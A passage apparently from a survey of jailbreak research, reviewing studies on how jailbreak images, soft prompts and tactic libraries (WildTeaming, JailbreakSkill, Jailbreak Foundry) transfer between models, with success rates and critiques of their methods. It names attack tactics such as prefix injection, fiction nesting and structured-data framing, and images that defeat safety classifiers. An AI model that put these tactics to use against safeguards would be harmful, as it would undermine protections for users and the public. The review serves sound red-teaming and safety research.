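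In an invented example, one network stores $(2,5)$ and outputs the first number, while another stores $(5,2)$ and outputs the second, so both output 2. An attack that subtracts 3 from the first stored number changes the first network's output to −1 but leaves the second's at 2.

If $Q$ is a random rotation, the best attack on the first network is as likely to push the second the wrong way as the right way. With $H$ internal numbers, the typical size of its effect, as a fraction of the effect on the first network, is about

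$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For 4,096 numbers that is 1.2%.

To make a jailbreak image, the attacker changes pixels, and every model receives the same pixels, so this is a data-space attack by the definition above. Gupta and colleagues class it with representation-space attacks because they regard text as a vision-language model's real data, and the image as a disturbance that the connector feeds into the language model. Their classification is reasonable if connectors differ a lot, but it is a claim about how particular models work, which the proof can't establish.

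### The experiments on transfer

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks that changed the pixels worked about as well on new classifiers as on the ones they were designed for. Attacks that changed a layer's internal values transferred much less, and transferred best in the first layer, where the networks had presumably diverged least.

The language model experiments used soft prompts, which are sequences of 80 vectors that the attacker inserts where the model would normally receive tokens. Soft prompts optimised on one model mostly had no effect on independently developed models of the same width. This agrees with the hypothesis but is a weak test of it, since there was little reason to expect vectors tuned to one model's internal representations to work on another model.

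They then ran GCG on pairs of Prismatic models and tried the suffixes on 14 others from the family. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. The type of image encoder made little difference, which is unsurprising because the prompts contained no images. The result shows that these models can share weaknesses, so a general resistance to transfer doesn't explain why the image jailbreaks failed to carry over.

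Two further experiments tested when representation-space attacks do transfer. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and saved versions during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts now transferred consistently. The average cosine similarity between the internal vectors of any two of these models was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

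A second measure, CKA, was less useful. It compares which inputs each of two models represents as similar, and some independent models scored as high as 0.99. Rotating a model's representations doesn't change the CKA score, but rotation is what defeats the attack in the mathematical argument. A high score therefore can't show that two models are aligned in the way a representation-space attack needs.

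In the second experiment, Gupta and colleagues examined vision-language models directly. Just after the connector, no two models represented the same test images similarly. By the last layer, the representations were similar again in models that shared a language model. When the researchers skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the vectors that the language model receives, the attacks transferred. This is the best evidence that the connector is the obstacle, and it fits the failed transfer to the model with the separately trained connector. An ordinary user could not carry out this attack, because users can upload a picture but can't insert vectors behind the connector.

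Gupta and colleagues did not test models like Chameleon. They suggest that the Chameleon models also represent images too differently for jailbreaks to transfer, but these models have no connector, so a connector can't be what blocked transfer in their case.

### Later jailbreak images

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, proposed a different cause. They found that shifting the source model's weights by as little as 0.0002 can make a jailbreak image fail, and traced this to the image's reliance on fine-grained pixel patterns and on features in the model's early layers. Their method, which discourages both, raised success on the open model Idefics3 from 53% to 64% of 100 requests.

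Those figures are for up to 100 different images per request. With one image, the rates were 36% and 42%. On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the new method succeeded on no more than 5% of requests in any test, even with 100 images. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the models gave harmful answers without an attack. On LLaVA-1.6, another open target, their method reached 44% on a standard set of requests called AdvBench, but a later study found that this model gave harmful answers to 21% of the same requests with no attack. Trying each request 100 times without an attack might have closed much of that gap.

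That later study provides much better evidence of transfer. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL. They restricted the image by randomly moving, rotating and resizing it during the search and by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They also rewarded answers close in meaning to the target answer, rather than requiring its exact words. The attack adds text that asks for a list of steps and a set opening phrase, much like prefix injection, so a fair test must also try the text without the image. The table gives success rates on AdvBench.

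| Model | No attack | Text only | Unrestricted image | Restricted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (source) | 0% | 10% | 63% | 73% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2% | 10% | 28% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0% | 2% | 36% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2% | 2% | 9% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21% | 91% | 80% | 93% |

The image added almost nothing on LLaVA-1.6, which the text alone had already jailbroken, but it made a large difference on the other three targets. The answers also scored higher on StrongREJECT, so the image did more than suppress refusals. The unrestricted image worked well on the source and poorly on Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, as we would expect from Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion about too much freedom.

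The evidence for commercial models is weaker. Average success on three small commercial models rose from 20% to 32%, but the test set left out the most harmful requests, and there was no test of the text alone. Among open models, transfer generally declined as the target model got larger.

These results count against the strong claim that jailbreak images can't transfer unless the models' representations are already aligned. They don't refute the role of the connector, because Cui and colleagues did not measure how similarly their models represent images after it. They chose targets from different families or training pipelines, but did not compare the encoders. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a single image worked on 53% of requests with InstructBLIP, even though InstructBLIP used an encoder called EVA-CLIP and the source model, LLaVA-1.5, used a different CLIP encoder. Without a no-attack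 rate for comparison, this only suggests that transfer doesn't require the same encoder. The 2024 experiments are much firmer evidence that having the same encoder is not enough for transfer.

### Images that models misdescribe

Image attacks with a different goal transfer much better. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that models would describe a different scene. They changed each pixel by at most 16/255, about 6% of its range, until three CLIP encoders represented the photograph much like a chosen target picture and its caption. The search didn't use a connector or a chatbot.

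The altered photographs worked on all 24 vision-language models tested. They succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged the tested model's description similar enough to a description of the target picture. Chance matches can't explain much of this success, because the two weakest older methods averaged only 2.1% and 0.6% under the same rule.

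These images change only how a model describes their content, so they are not jailbreaks, but they can still defeat a safety check. Nie and colleagues altered violent, sexual and other unsafe pictures and asked models to classify them. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

Related encoders may account for some of this transfer. The attack did best on LLaVA-1.6, at 95.5%, and earlier LLaVA models use CLIP. Outsiders can't check this explanation for most commercial models because the companies don't publish their encoders. Encoders also differ in ways that should limit transfer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that two encoders gave weight to different regions of the same picture, and that the regions that mattered to an encoder alone were not the ones LLaVA relied on when answering.

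Nie and colleagues' results show that an image can have its intended effect through many different connectors. A likely reason is that developers train every connector to convey what a picture shows. If several encoders represent an altered photograph as a market, each connector will pass "market" on to its language model, even if the connectors represent the idea differently. An unrestricted jailbreak image has no such shared meaning and may work only through the unusual vectors that one connector produces.

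The restricted jailbreak images fit this account, because letter-like shapes appeared in them as a result of random movement and smoothing. Cui and colleagues think these shapes transfer because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures. They did not test this by removing the shapes while leaving the rest of the image intact.

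## Libraries of jailbreak tactics that are combined and revised

Some researchers collect many small tactics from jailbreaks that have worked, such as a fictional setting or an unusual output format, and write software that combines the tactics into new attacks. They don't look for a single cause behind the jailbreaks. Each tactic is narrower than either of the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed, and it usually comes with no explanation of why it works.

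### Tactics from real conversations

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and other institutions, describes a system that took its tactics from public logs of people's conversations with chatbots. Nobody had asked these people to test the chatbots' defences. The researchers extracted the tactics in five steps:

1. Collect conversations that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged as harmful.
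2. Send each prompt to a model with little safety training, and keep the prompts that got a harmful answer (about 16,850).
3. Read about 200 of these by hand and define 35 tactics.
4. Have GPT-4 read every prompt, separate the plain request from its disguise, and list the tactics used, including new ones.
5. Group tactics whose definitions have similar meanings.

This produced 105,438 examples of tactics in 5,688 groups, with about six examples per prompt. The researchers grouped tactics by definition rather than name because tactics with very different names sometimes had the same definition. Some groups were new to the research literature, such as blaming the model for not complying or presenting harmful material as humour.

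The procedure finds tactics that appear in successful prompts, but it doesn't test whether each one helped. A prompt with six tactics may have worked because of only one of them, or because the lightly trained model would have answered the plain request anyway.

WildTeaming builds a new attack by picking several tactics at random and having a language model rewrite a request using them. Two classifiers then discard attacks that are off topic or no longer harmful. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, to compare WildTeaming with PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's replies. On GPT-4, WildTeaming found a working attack for 79.9% of requests and PAIR for 78.6%, so the tactics gave almost no advantage in finding one working attack per request.

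WildTeaming's library of tactics gave it a large advantage over PAIR in finding several different attacks on the same request. Researchers measured how often each method found one, two, three, four or five different attacks within 30 attempts, and averaged the five rates. WildTeaming scored 60.1% on GPT-4 and PAIR scored 44.9%. On Vicuna 7B, the scores were 88.1% and 59.5%. Two attacks counted as different if their texts were dissimilar enough, so they could still exploit the same weakness.

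Every attack in this comparison also included one fixed tactic, similar to prefix injection, that supplied the opening of the answer. When this tactic was optional in a separate test on Vicuna, the variety score fell only from 86.8% to 80.5%, still far above PAIR's 56.1%.

### Training a model on the recombined tactics

The same researchers used WildTeaming to make WildJailbreak, a safety training dataset of 262,000 prompts with suitable answers. It includes plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, and harmless prompts that resemble each kind. They trained Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of this dataset. In the table, the first three columns of figures give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless jailbreak-like prompts that the model refused.

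| Safety data added | Plain requests | WildTeaming jailbreaks | DAN jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only, both styles | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

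A model trained only on plain prompts refused nearly all plain harmful requests but still complied with more than half of the WildTeaming jailbreaks. Mismatched generalization predicts this result. The researchers knew what the added safety data covered, whereas Wei and colleagues could only guess for commercial models. The model trained only on harmful prompts had partly learned to refuse the jailbreak style itself, since it refused 54.4% of harmless prompts written in that style.

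The fall in attack success from 71.0% to 1.7% overstates the general benefit, because WildTeaming produced both the training and the test jailbreaks. The DAN prompts came from another source, and their success rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. General ability hardly changed. The trained model scored slightly lower on one test of instruction following and higher on another. All the test prompts were fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker could search for combinations of tactics that still work on the trained model.

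### The number of combinations

In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out how much such an attacker could gain. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*. In their game, the attacker hides a request using $k$ tactics from a list of $|S|$. The defender divides a limited budget $c$ among all pairs of a request and a combination of tactics. The more the defender allocates to a pair, the likelier it is to block that attack. The attacker responds with the combination the defender blocks least often.

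In the simplest version, effort against one combination gives no protection against any other. The defender then does best by spending the whole budget on the likeliest request and spreading it evenly over the combinations. If $p(i)$ is the probability that the attacker wants request $i$, the attacker's success rate is

$$J^*=1-\frac{c}{\binom{|S|}{k}}\,\max_i p(i).$$

For example, suppose there is only one harmful request, the list has 16 tactics and the defender's budget is 12. With single tactics, the attacker succeeds 25% of the time. Using the 120 possible pairs raises the rate to 90%, and using the 560 possible sets of three raises it to 98%.

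The result depends heavily on the assumption that protection against one combination of tactics never carries over to another. If it carried over fully, the defender could block every attack on that request with a budget of 1. Real models fall somewhere between. For example, training on WildTeaming's combinations also made DAN prompts from other sources less successful. The simple version of the game also counts every attack that gets past the defence as a full success, although combining many tactics can garble a request. Wu and colleagues account for this in a more realistic version.

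They tested an attack based on the game with ten tactics. It first sends five prompts for each combination to find weak points, then concentrates on those. On GPT-3.5, the share of responses that got past a filter and gave at least some help was 20% with two tactics to choose from, 31% with five and 45% with ten. Using pairs of tactics raised it only to 50%, a small rise for such a large increase in possible combinations. Longer lists also gave the attack more test prompts for finding a weakness, so the number of tactics may not explain the whole increase.

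Wu and colleagues also propose a defence that misleads the attacker. The defender sometimes pretends to comply but returns a harmless answer, so the attacker mistakes that combination of tactics for a weak point and keeps using it. The defender can then concentrate its budget on that combination, and the number of possible combinations no longer appears in the formula. The defence substantially reduced the attacks' success in their tests, but an attacker who carefully checks whether the answers are useful would be harder to mislead.

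### Learning which tactics to combine

An attacker can't try every combination. WildJailbreak's public files list about 50,000 requests and 13,000 tactics, which gives more than 8 trillion ways to choose one request and two tactics. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One replaced WildTeaming's random selection with a method that learns from results.

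At each attempt, the system draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic. A small neural network estimates how well each will do and how uncertain that estimate is. The system then draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a wider spread when the estimate is less certain, and uses the combination with the highest score. This method, Thompson sampling, mostly favours combinations with high estimates but sometimes tries one whose estimate is very uncertain. A language model writes the attack, a judge scores the target's answer, and the network learns from the judge's score. The system never reuses a combination that has succeeded.

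The researchers compared a setting that explores widely with one that concentrates on what has worked. The table gives success rates over 10,000 attempts.

| Target | Random choice | Wide exploration | Concentrated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The system chooses the request as well as the tactic, so these gains come partly from choosing easier requests. On Llama 3 70B, random choice had 876 successes on 864 different requests. The concentrated search had about five times as many successes (4,500) but covered only 22% more requests (1,052). Wide exploration had far fewer successes but covered 1,321 requests. A developer who wants to know how many kinds of request a model will answer would learn more from wide exploration, despite its lower success rate.

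Zymet and colleagues then used a network trained on one target against another without further training. This resembles playing the trained Go opponent against a second program, except that the attack text is new each time. The concentrated network trained on Mistral succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama 3, compared with 8.8% for random choice and 45.0% for a network trained on Llama 3 itself. The network trained on Llama 3 succeeded 55.5% of the time on Mistral, almost as often as the one trained on Mistral (56.7%). Some of this transfer may come from requests that both models answer readily.

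HarmBench uses a fixed set of requests, so the system can't choose them. With up to 150 attempts per request, the system succeeded on all the requests with Mistral and 93.4% with Llama 3. The best competing method scored 97.6% with Mistral and 67.2% with Llama 3, but the researchers took those figures from an earlier paper. They also did not report results for random tactics with the same 150 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, about 95% of requests would succeed within 150 attempts, so the high rates are weak evidence that the learning helped.

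*MAJIC* (2025) keeps a table of how likely each tactic is to succeed after another has failed, and updates it during the attack. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) uses Thompson sampling to choose among known jailbreaks. Some practice requests were deliberately ordered so that a simpler rule, which gives every jailbreak the same short trial, would choose badly. On Llama 3.1 70B, the jailbreak chosen by that rule later succeeded 5.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for Thompson sampling.

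### A library of 16 tactics

These systems learn how to use a fixed list of tactics. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that builds its own list. When one attempt scores higher than an earlier one, a language model describes what changed between them. The system saves this description as a tactic and looks it up later when a target gives a similar reply. The higher score may also be due to chance or to a change that the description leaves out.

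*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces published attacks to 16 tactics, each a reusable procedure for rewriting a request. Six disguise the wording, for example with encodings, emojis or a mixture of languages. Three present the request as something to complete, such as a program or a table, and seven put it in a setting such as a story, a historical inquiry or a security audit. If a published attack relied on a long search, the researchers kept only a rewriting step that could work alone. Unlike some other software, JailbreakSkill isn't designed to rebuild whole attacks from papers.

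The researchers tested the 16 tactics on eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The tactic with the highest average success rate, 42.1%, turns the request into a kind of word equation, but it never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with AdvBench. The best single tactic for each model and benchmark, chosen after seeing the results, succeeded in 54.0% of cases. At least one tactic worked in 72.6% of cases.

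That comparison gives the best tactic one attempt per request and the library 16. With 16 attempts, the best tactic would probably have closed some of the gap. Other evidence also suggests that the tactics complement one another. Averaged across models, about 7 tactics succeeded on at least one AdvBench request where every other tactic failed, and about 11 did so on HarmBench. Some of these unique successes would occur by chance, since the researchers tried each tactic only once per request.

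The system's first stage tries up to ten of the tactics on each request and stops at the first success. To decide which to try next, it gives tactic $j$ a score for the type of harm $r$ that the request involves:

$$\bar z_{j,r}+0.45\sqrt{\frac{\log N_r}{n_{j,r}}}.$$

The first term is the tactic's average judge score on that type of harm. The second is a bonus for rarely tried tactics, which shrinks as the system gathers more results for the tactic. $n_{j,r}$ is the number of times the system has tried this tactic on that type of harm, and $N_r$ is the number of times it has tried any tactic on it. The system first tries any tactics it has never used on that type of harm.

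Suppose judge scores run from 0 to 1 and the system has made 100 attempts on fraud requests. It has tried role play 64 times with an average score of 0.50, and table completion 4 times with an average of 0.30. Adding their bonuses of 0.12 and 0.48 gives role play a total of 0.62 and table completion 0.78, so the system tries table completion next. If table completion still averages 0.30 after 12 more attempts, its total falls to 0.54 and role play moves ahead.

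The researchers compared this rule with trying the same tactics in random order, also with up to ten attempts. The rule raised success from 63.9% to 72.0% on AdvBench and from 60.7% to 68.1% on HarmBench. The comparison is fair because only the order differs. Order matters because, for many requests, only a few tactics work. If only one of the 16 tactics works on a request, a random selection of ten leaves it out 37.5% of the time.

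### Diagnosing failures and writing new tactics

The second stage works on the requests that the first stage failed to solve. It groups them by type of harm, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks a sample of the failed attempts for three problems: the target detected the harm and refused, the rewriting lost the original request, or the prompt gave too little context for a useful answer. Claude then recommends refining one tactic, combining two, or inventing a new one. The system writes the tactic, tries it on the unsolved requests, and keeps it if it solves at least one.

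Wen and colleagues published part of one such run, which began with 123 unsolved requests about fraud and theft on GPT-5.4. Sixteen new tactics had already failed, and many of them disguised the request as a gap in a compliance document. GPT-5.4 named the harmful activity in its refusals, so Claude concluded that the model understood the request and that more context would not help. It recommended changing the format from prose to a structured data file. The first version scored 4 on one request, and Claude recommended making the request less conspicuous. The refined tactic later worked on 23.6% of new AdvBench requests with GPT-5.4.

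The diagnosis resembles how a researcher reverse engineers an attack, but the system tests it only by checking whether the next tactic works, and that tactic might succeed for some other reason. The main experiments don't compare writing new tactics with and without diagnosis, so they don't measure how much it contributed. The rule for keeping a tactic is also lenient. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a worthless tactic tried on 123 requests would solve at least one of them 71% of the time.

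### Gains from the second stage and from extra attempts

For the five models that went through both stages, average attack success rose from 56.7% after the first stage to 74.2% after the second on AdvBench, and from 54.5% to 67.9% on HarmBench. But the first-stage results are based on up to 10 attempts per request and the second-stage results on up to 30, so the extra attempts may explain some of the increase. The formula for repeated attempts can't separate their effect from that of the second stage because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, adaptive attacks need not meet its assumptions.

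The competing methods are a better check because Wen and colleagues ran them with both 10 and 30 attempts. TAP develops several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and nests it in a scenario. The table gives averages over the same five models.

| Method | AdvBench, 10 attempts | AdvBench, 30 attempts | HarmBench, 10 attempts | HarmBench, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
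| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% | 74.2% | 54.5% | 67.9% |
| TAP | 62.8% | 75.1% | 39.8% | 51.1% |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1% | 57.5% | 45.7% | 63.5% |
| PAIR | 33.2% | 46.5% | 33.2% | 43.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.5% | 52.5% | 17.9% | 39.7% |

The other methods gained 10 to 26 percentage points from the extra attempts. JailbreakSkill's gains were within that range, at 17.5 points on AdvBench and 13.4 on HarmBench. With equal budgets, TAP led on AdvBench at both 10 and 30 attempts. JailbreakSkill led on HarmBench, but its lead over ReNeLLM shrank from 8.8 points to 4.4 after the second stage. A direct test would have been to give the first stage 20 more attempts, starting with the six tactics it had not yet tried on each request.

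The exception is GPT-5.4 on AdvBench, where JailbreakSkill's success rate rose from 13.9% to 62.5% while the other methods gained between 9 and 16 points. The new tactics probably account for much of this rise. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that extra attempts help more against stronger models, but the other methods had the same extra attempts against GPT-5.4. On HarmBench, though, JailbreakSkill gained 14.2 points against GPT-5.4, about the same as ReNeLLM's 14.0. Against the other four models, its average gain on AdvBench was about 10 points, the smallest of any method. It had little room to improve against GPT-4.1, where it already succeeded 96.9% of the time.

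At equal budgets, JailbreakSkill also had higher StrongREJECT scores, averaged over all responses, with 0.76 on HarmBench compared with 0.55 for the best competing method. It made fewer calls to the model that writes the attacks, about 8 per request in the 30-attempt tests compared with 102 for TAP. However, only JailbreakSkill had help from Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the methods used the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B to write the attack prompts, because the researchers thought a leading model might refuse to write them.

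### Seven new tactics on other models

Wen and colleagues tested whether the new tactics worked on other requests and other models. They chose the seven tactics that had solved the most requests in the second stage and applied each one to new requests from the same benchmark, producing one prompt per request. They sent each prompt unchanged to the source model, on which the tactic had been developed, and to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM 5.2, which had not been used to develop any of these tactics. The table shortens the system's own labels for the tactics.

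| Tactic | Source model | Success on source | Success on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Success on GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-pattern | GPT-5.4 | 46.5% | 77.2% | 58.4% |
| JSON schema | GPT-5.4 | 23.6% | 33.6% | 6.4% |
| Transcript | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 55.6% | 32.3% |
| Research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Implicit | GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Forensic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.3% | 30.4% | 23.9% |
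| Antagonist | GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 60.7% | 55.4% |
| Average | – | 36.2% | 40.6% | 25.6% |

This is a test of input transfer because the prompts stayed the same. The averages are high for one attempt per request, but results varied widely between tactics. Two tactics worked better on both new models than on their source, while the "implicit" tactic fell from 44.4% to zero on GLM 5.2. The higher average on DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be due more to the model than to the tactics, since the original 16 tactics had already succeeded on about 98% of requests there within ten attempts. Sending the plain requests to all three models would have helped separate the two effects.

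On 55 requests from another benchmark, the averages fell to 29.1% on the source models, 35.3% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 20.3% on GLM 5.2. The tactics therefore still worked on unfamiliar requests, but moderately less well.

The strict definition of success also affects the success rates in the table. The "research" tactic succeeded on only 3.0% of requests with GLM 5.2, but its answers had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.744, higher than the "forensic" tactic's 0.625. GPT-4o scored 57 of the 67 "research" answers a 3 or a 4, so GLM 5.2 often gave specific information without fully carrying out the request.

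## Software that turns attack papers into tests

JailbreakSkill reduces published attacks to 16 tactics, which its researchers identified by reading the attacks themselves. Three other systems use language models to read a paper and turn it into tests that a developer can run on a new model. The systems extract different things from a paper, which affects how much of the original attack remains in the tests.

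### From paper to test

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two AI agents. The first searches a research database for recent papers on jailbreaks. It scores each paper on how new the method is, how much it differs from attacks the system already has, and how well it reportedly works. The agent then proposes both published attacks that need only black-box access and new attacks that combine "core principles" from the papers. For each proposal, it names a weakness, explains why the attack should exploit it, and describes how to build and test the attack.

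Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the code for each proposal. The system tries the new attack on a few requests from HarmBench and revises it if it succeeds on fewer than 30% of them. The second agent chooses attacks for each harmful request and often applies several in a row, using a record of which combinations have worked before.

Fang and colleagues designed Jailbreak Foundry to copy published attacks, not to invent new ones. It divides the work among three models:

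1. A planner reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and writes a specification of the attack's steps, prompts and default settings.
2. A coder writes a program from the specification and checks that it runs.
3. An auditor compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and rejects it if anything is missing or different. The coder then fixes the program, for a limited number of rounds.

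If the paper comes with code, the models consult it for details that the paper leaves out. The system then runs its copy of the attack under conditions as close as possible to the original ones. Building a copy took 28 minutes on average.

The planner matters most, because the coder and the auditor both rely on its specification. Fang and colleagues tested this on GTA, an attack that presents a request as part of a game-theory scenario. When they replaced the planner with a different model, the copy's success rate fell from 100% to 46%. Without a planner, it was 94%. These are single runs, but they suggest that a bad specification can do more damage than no specification.

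Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Skill*, avoid writing a new program for each paper. Instead, a model fills in a standard record with these main parts:

- the weakness that the method is supposed to exploit
- the conditions the method needs, such as the type of access
- the steps in order, with what to expect at each one and when to stop
- what a tester may vary and what must stay the same
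- the passages in the paper that support each claim

Fixed rules turn the record into a package called a Skill. A model then uses the Skill to write a test for each harmful request. The tests can have several turns, but the model writes all the user's messages in advance. A Skill therefore can't fully reproduce a method such as PAIR, which revises its prompt after each reply.

Building a Skill took about 33,000 tokens per paper, compared with 3.9 million per attack for Jailbreak Foundry. But writing each test from a Skill took another 70,000 tokens, so the Skill's total would reach 3.9 million after about 55 tests. This comparison excludes the tokens needed to run Jailbreak Foundry's programs.

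### Average error and individual errors

Jailbreak Foundry's 30 copies succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often, on average, than the published attacks. This figure says little about any one copy, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If $p_i$ is the published success rate of attack $i$ and $r_i$ is the copy's rate, the average error and the average absolute error over $n$ attacks are

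$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-p_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_i-p_i|.$$

An invented example with four attacks shows how different they can be.

| Attack | Published rate | Copy's rate | Error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | −30 | 30 |
| B | 60% | 90% | +30 | 30 |
| C | 40% | 20% | −20 | 20 |
| D | 20% | 40% | +20 | 20 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25 |

The average error is zero, although every copy is wrong by at least 20 points. A developer who used these copies would also conclude that B is the strongest attack and C the weakest, when according to the papers A is the strongest and D the weakest.

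Jailbreak Foundry does much better, with an average absolute error of 5.7 points. But its average signed error is close to zero partly because Fang and colleagues corrected errors in only one direction. When a copy fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, another AI agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it. This reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6, which raised the average success rate across all 30 by about 1.7 points. Copies that succeeded too often got no correction, although four of them exceeded the published rate by more than 13 points.

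Paper2Skill's average is just as close to the published results, but its individual errors are much larger. Wu and colleagues compared six Skills with those results, using the same type of target model.

| Method | Main idea | Published rate | Skill's rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEA | A story with a happy ending | 90.4% | 79.8% | −10.6 |
| FITD | Requests that escalate gradually | 88.0% | 82.0% | −6.0 |
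| ICE | Concealed intent | 72.6% | 84.4% | +11.8 |
| GPP | An assigned persona | 71.2% | 71.2% | −0.1 |
| LSR | A change of linguistic style | 28.0% | 65.5% | +37.5 |
| SSR | Many low-risk steps | 87.0% | 53.0% | −34.0 |
| Average | – | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |

The average absolute error is 16.7 points, some of which may have nothing to do with the Skills. Wu and colleagues ran each method once, and about 10% of the tests had no clear result, which lowered the success rates. They also note differences in the samples and the judging. Even so, the LSR Skill may well be a stronger attack than the one in the paper. If so, it could still be a useful test, but its 65.5% success rate would be poor evidence of how well the original method works.

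### Success without a faithful copy

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, first from each attack's paper alone and then with its authors' code as well. Adding the code raised average success from 66.5% to 86.3%. GTA gained 49 points, while two other attacks gained about 5 each.

The original papers reported an average of 77.0% for these five attacks, so the copies made with the code succeeded too often. On four of the five, the copy made without the code was closer to the published rate. One version of SATA, which masks sensitive words and has the model fill them in, had a published rate of 68%. The copy made without the code reached 53%, and the copy made with it reached 88%. Fang and colleagues attribute the high figure partly to stronger retries, which change the attack. They chose some of the five attacks because those copies had exceeded the published rates by the most, so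 the other attacks may not show the same pattern.

A copy can also follow the original procedure closely and still have a different success rate. Fang and colleagues compared four copies with the original code on eight criteria, including the order of the steps, the prompts and the search. They found only minor discrepancies, even for ReNeLLM, whose copy had a success rate 13.5 percentage points higher than the original's.

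An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows more clearly why a Skill's success is weak evidence that it is faithful to the paper. For each of nine papers, they built Skills from different selections of the text, then tried each Skill on 20 requests with GPT-4o. The table covers five of the 12 selections.

| Text used to build the Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Parts of the beginning, middle and end | 60.6% |
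| One method paragraph, chosen using a list of the method's key facts | 42.8% |
| The first substantial method paragraph | 35.0% |
| The beginning of the paper only | 33.3% |
| One background paragraph | 32.2% |

The background paragraph was about as long as the chosen method paragraph. Tests based on it succeeded almost a third of the time, even though it wasn't about the method. The model that wrote the tests may have drawn on jailbreaks it already knew, or GPT-4o may have been willing to answer some of the requests without a jailbreak. Either way, a developer can't assume that a successful test uses the paper's method.

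Wu and colleagues therefore also scored the contents of the Skills. $P$ is the share of a Skill's claims that the paper supports, and $R$ is the share of the method's core facts that the Skill keeps, with half credit for partial matches. They combined the two as

$$100\times\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Paper2Skill scored 87.9 on average. A version that skipped the standard record scored 69.0, and one that kept the record but left out the links to supporting passages scored 77.5. Both parts seem to help, but Wu and colleagues reused older Skills for the full system and built new ones for the other two versions, possibly from different amounts of text. They also used language models to score the Skills. By this scoring, one in ten of the full system's Skills contained a severe error.

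### Thirty attacks on ten models

After getting 30 attacks running in the same software, Fang and colleagues tried them all on the same ten models. They used requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, and kept each attack's original settings. On six or more models, 20 of the attacks succeeded on at least half the requests, and 13 of those succeeded on at least 70%. The strongest attacks exceeded 90% on as many as eight models.

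The methods transferred fairly broadly, but some of the models were not really new targets. For 28 of the 30 attacks, Fang and colleagues had matched a published result on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so high success on those two models mostly confirms what the papers had reported. Sixteen attacks also construct a prompt without searching for one that works on the target. Rerunning such a method on another model may produce much the same prompt, so for these attacks, method transfer is close to input transfer.

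The attacks' average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 71.4% on the open model Qwen3-14B. No attack scored below 50% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fang and colleagues don't report how often the models answered requests without an attack, and some attacks got more attempts than others, so some of this success may reflect weak refusals or repeated attempts.

On GPT-5.1, the average attack success rate was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. Six attacks never worked, including TAP and DeepInception, which nests a request in layers of fiction. Two versions of JAIL-CON, which mixes two tasks in one prompt, succeeded 94% and 90% of the time. Testing GPT-5.1 with only the six failed attacks would have made it look secure.

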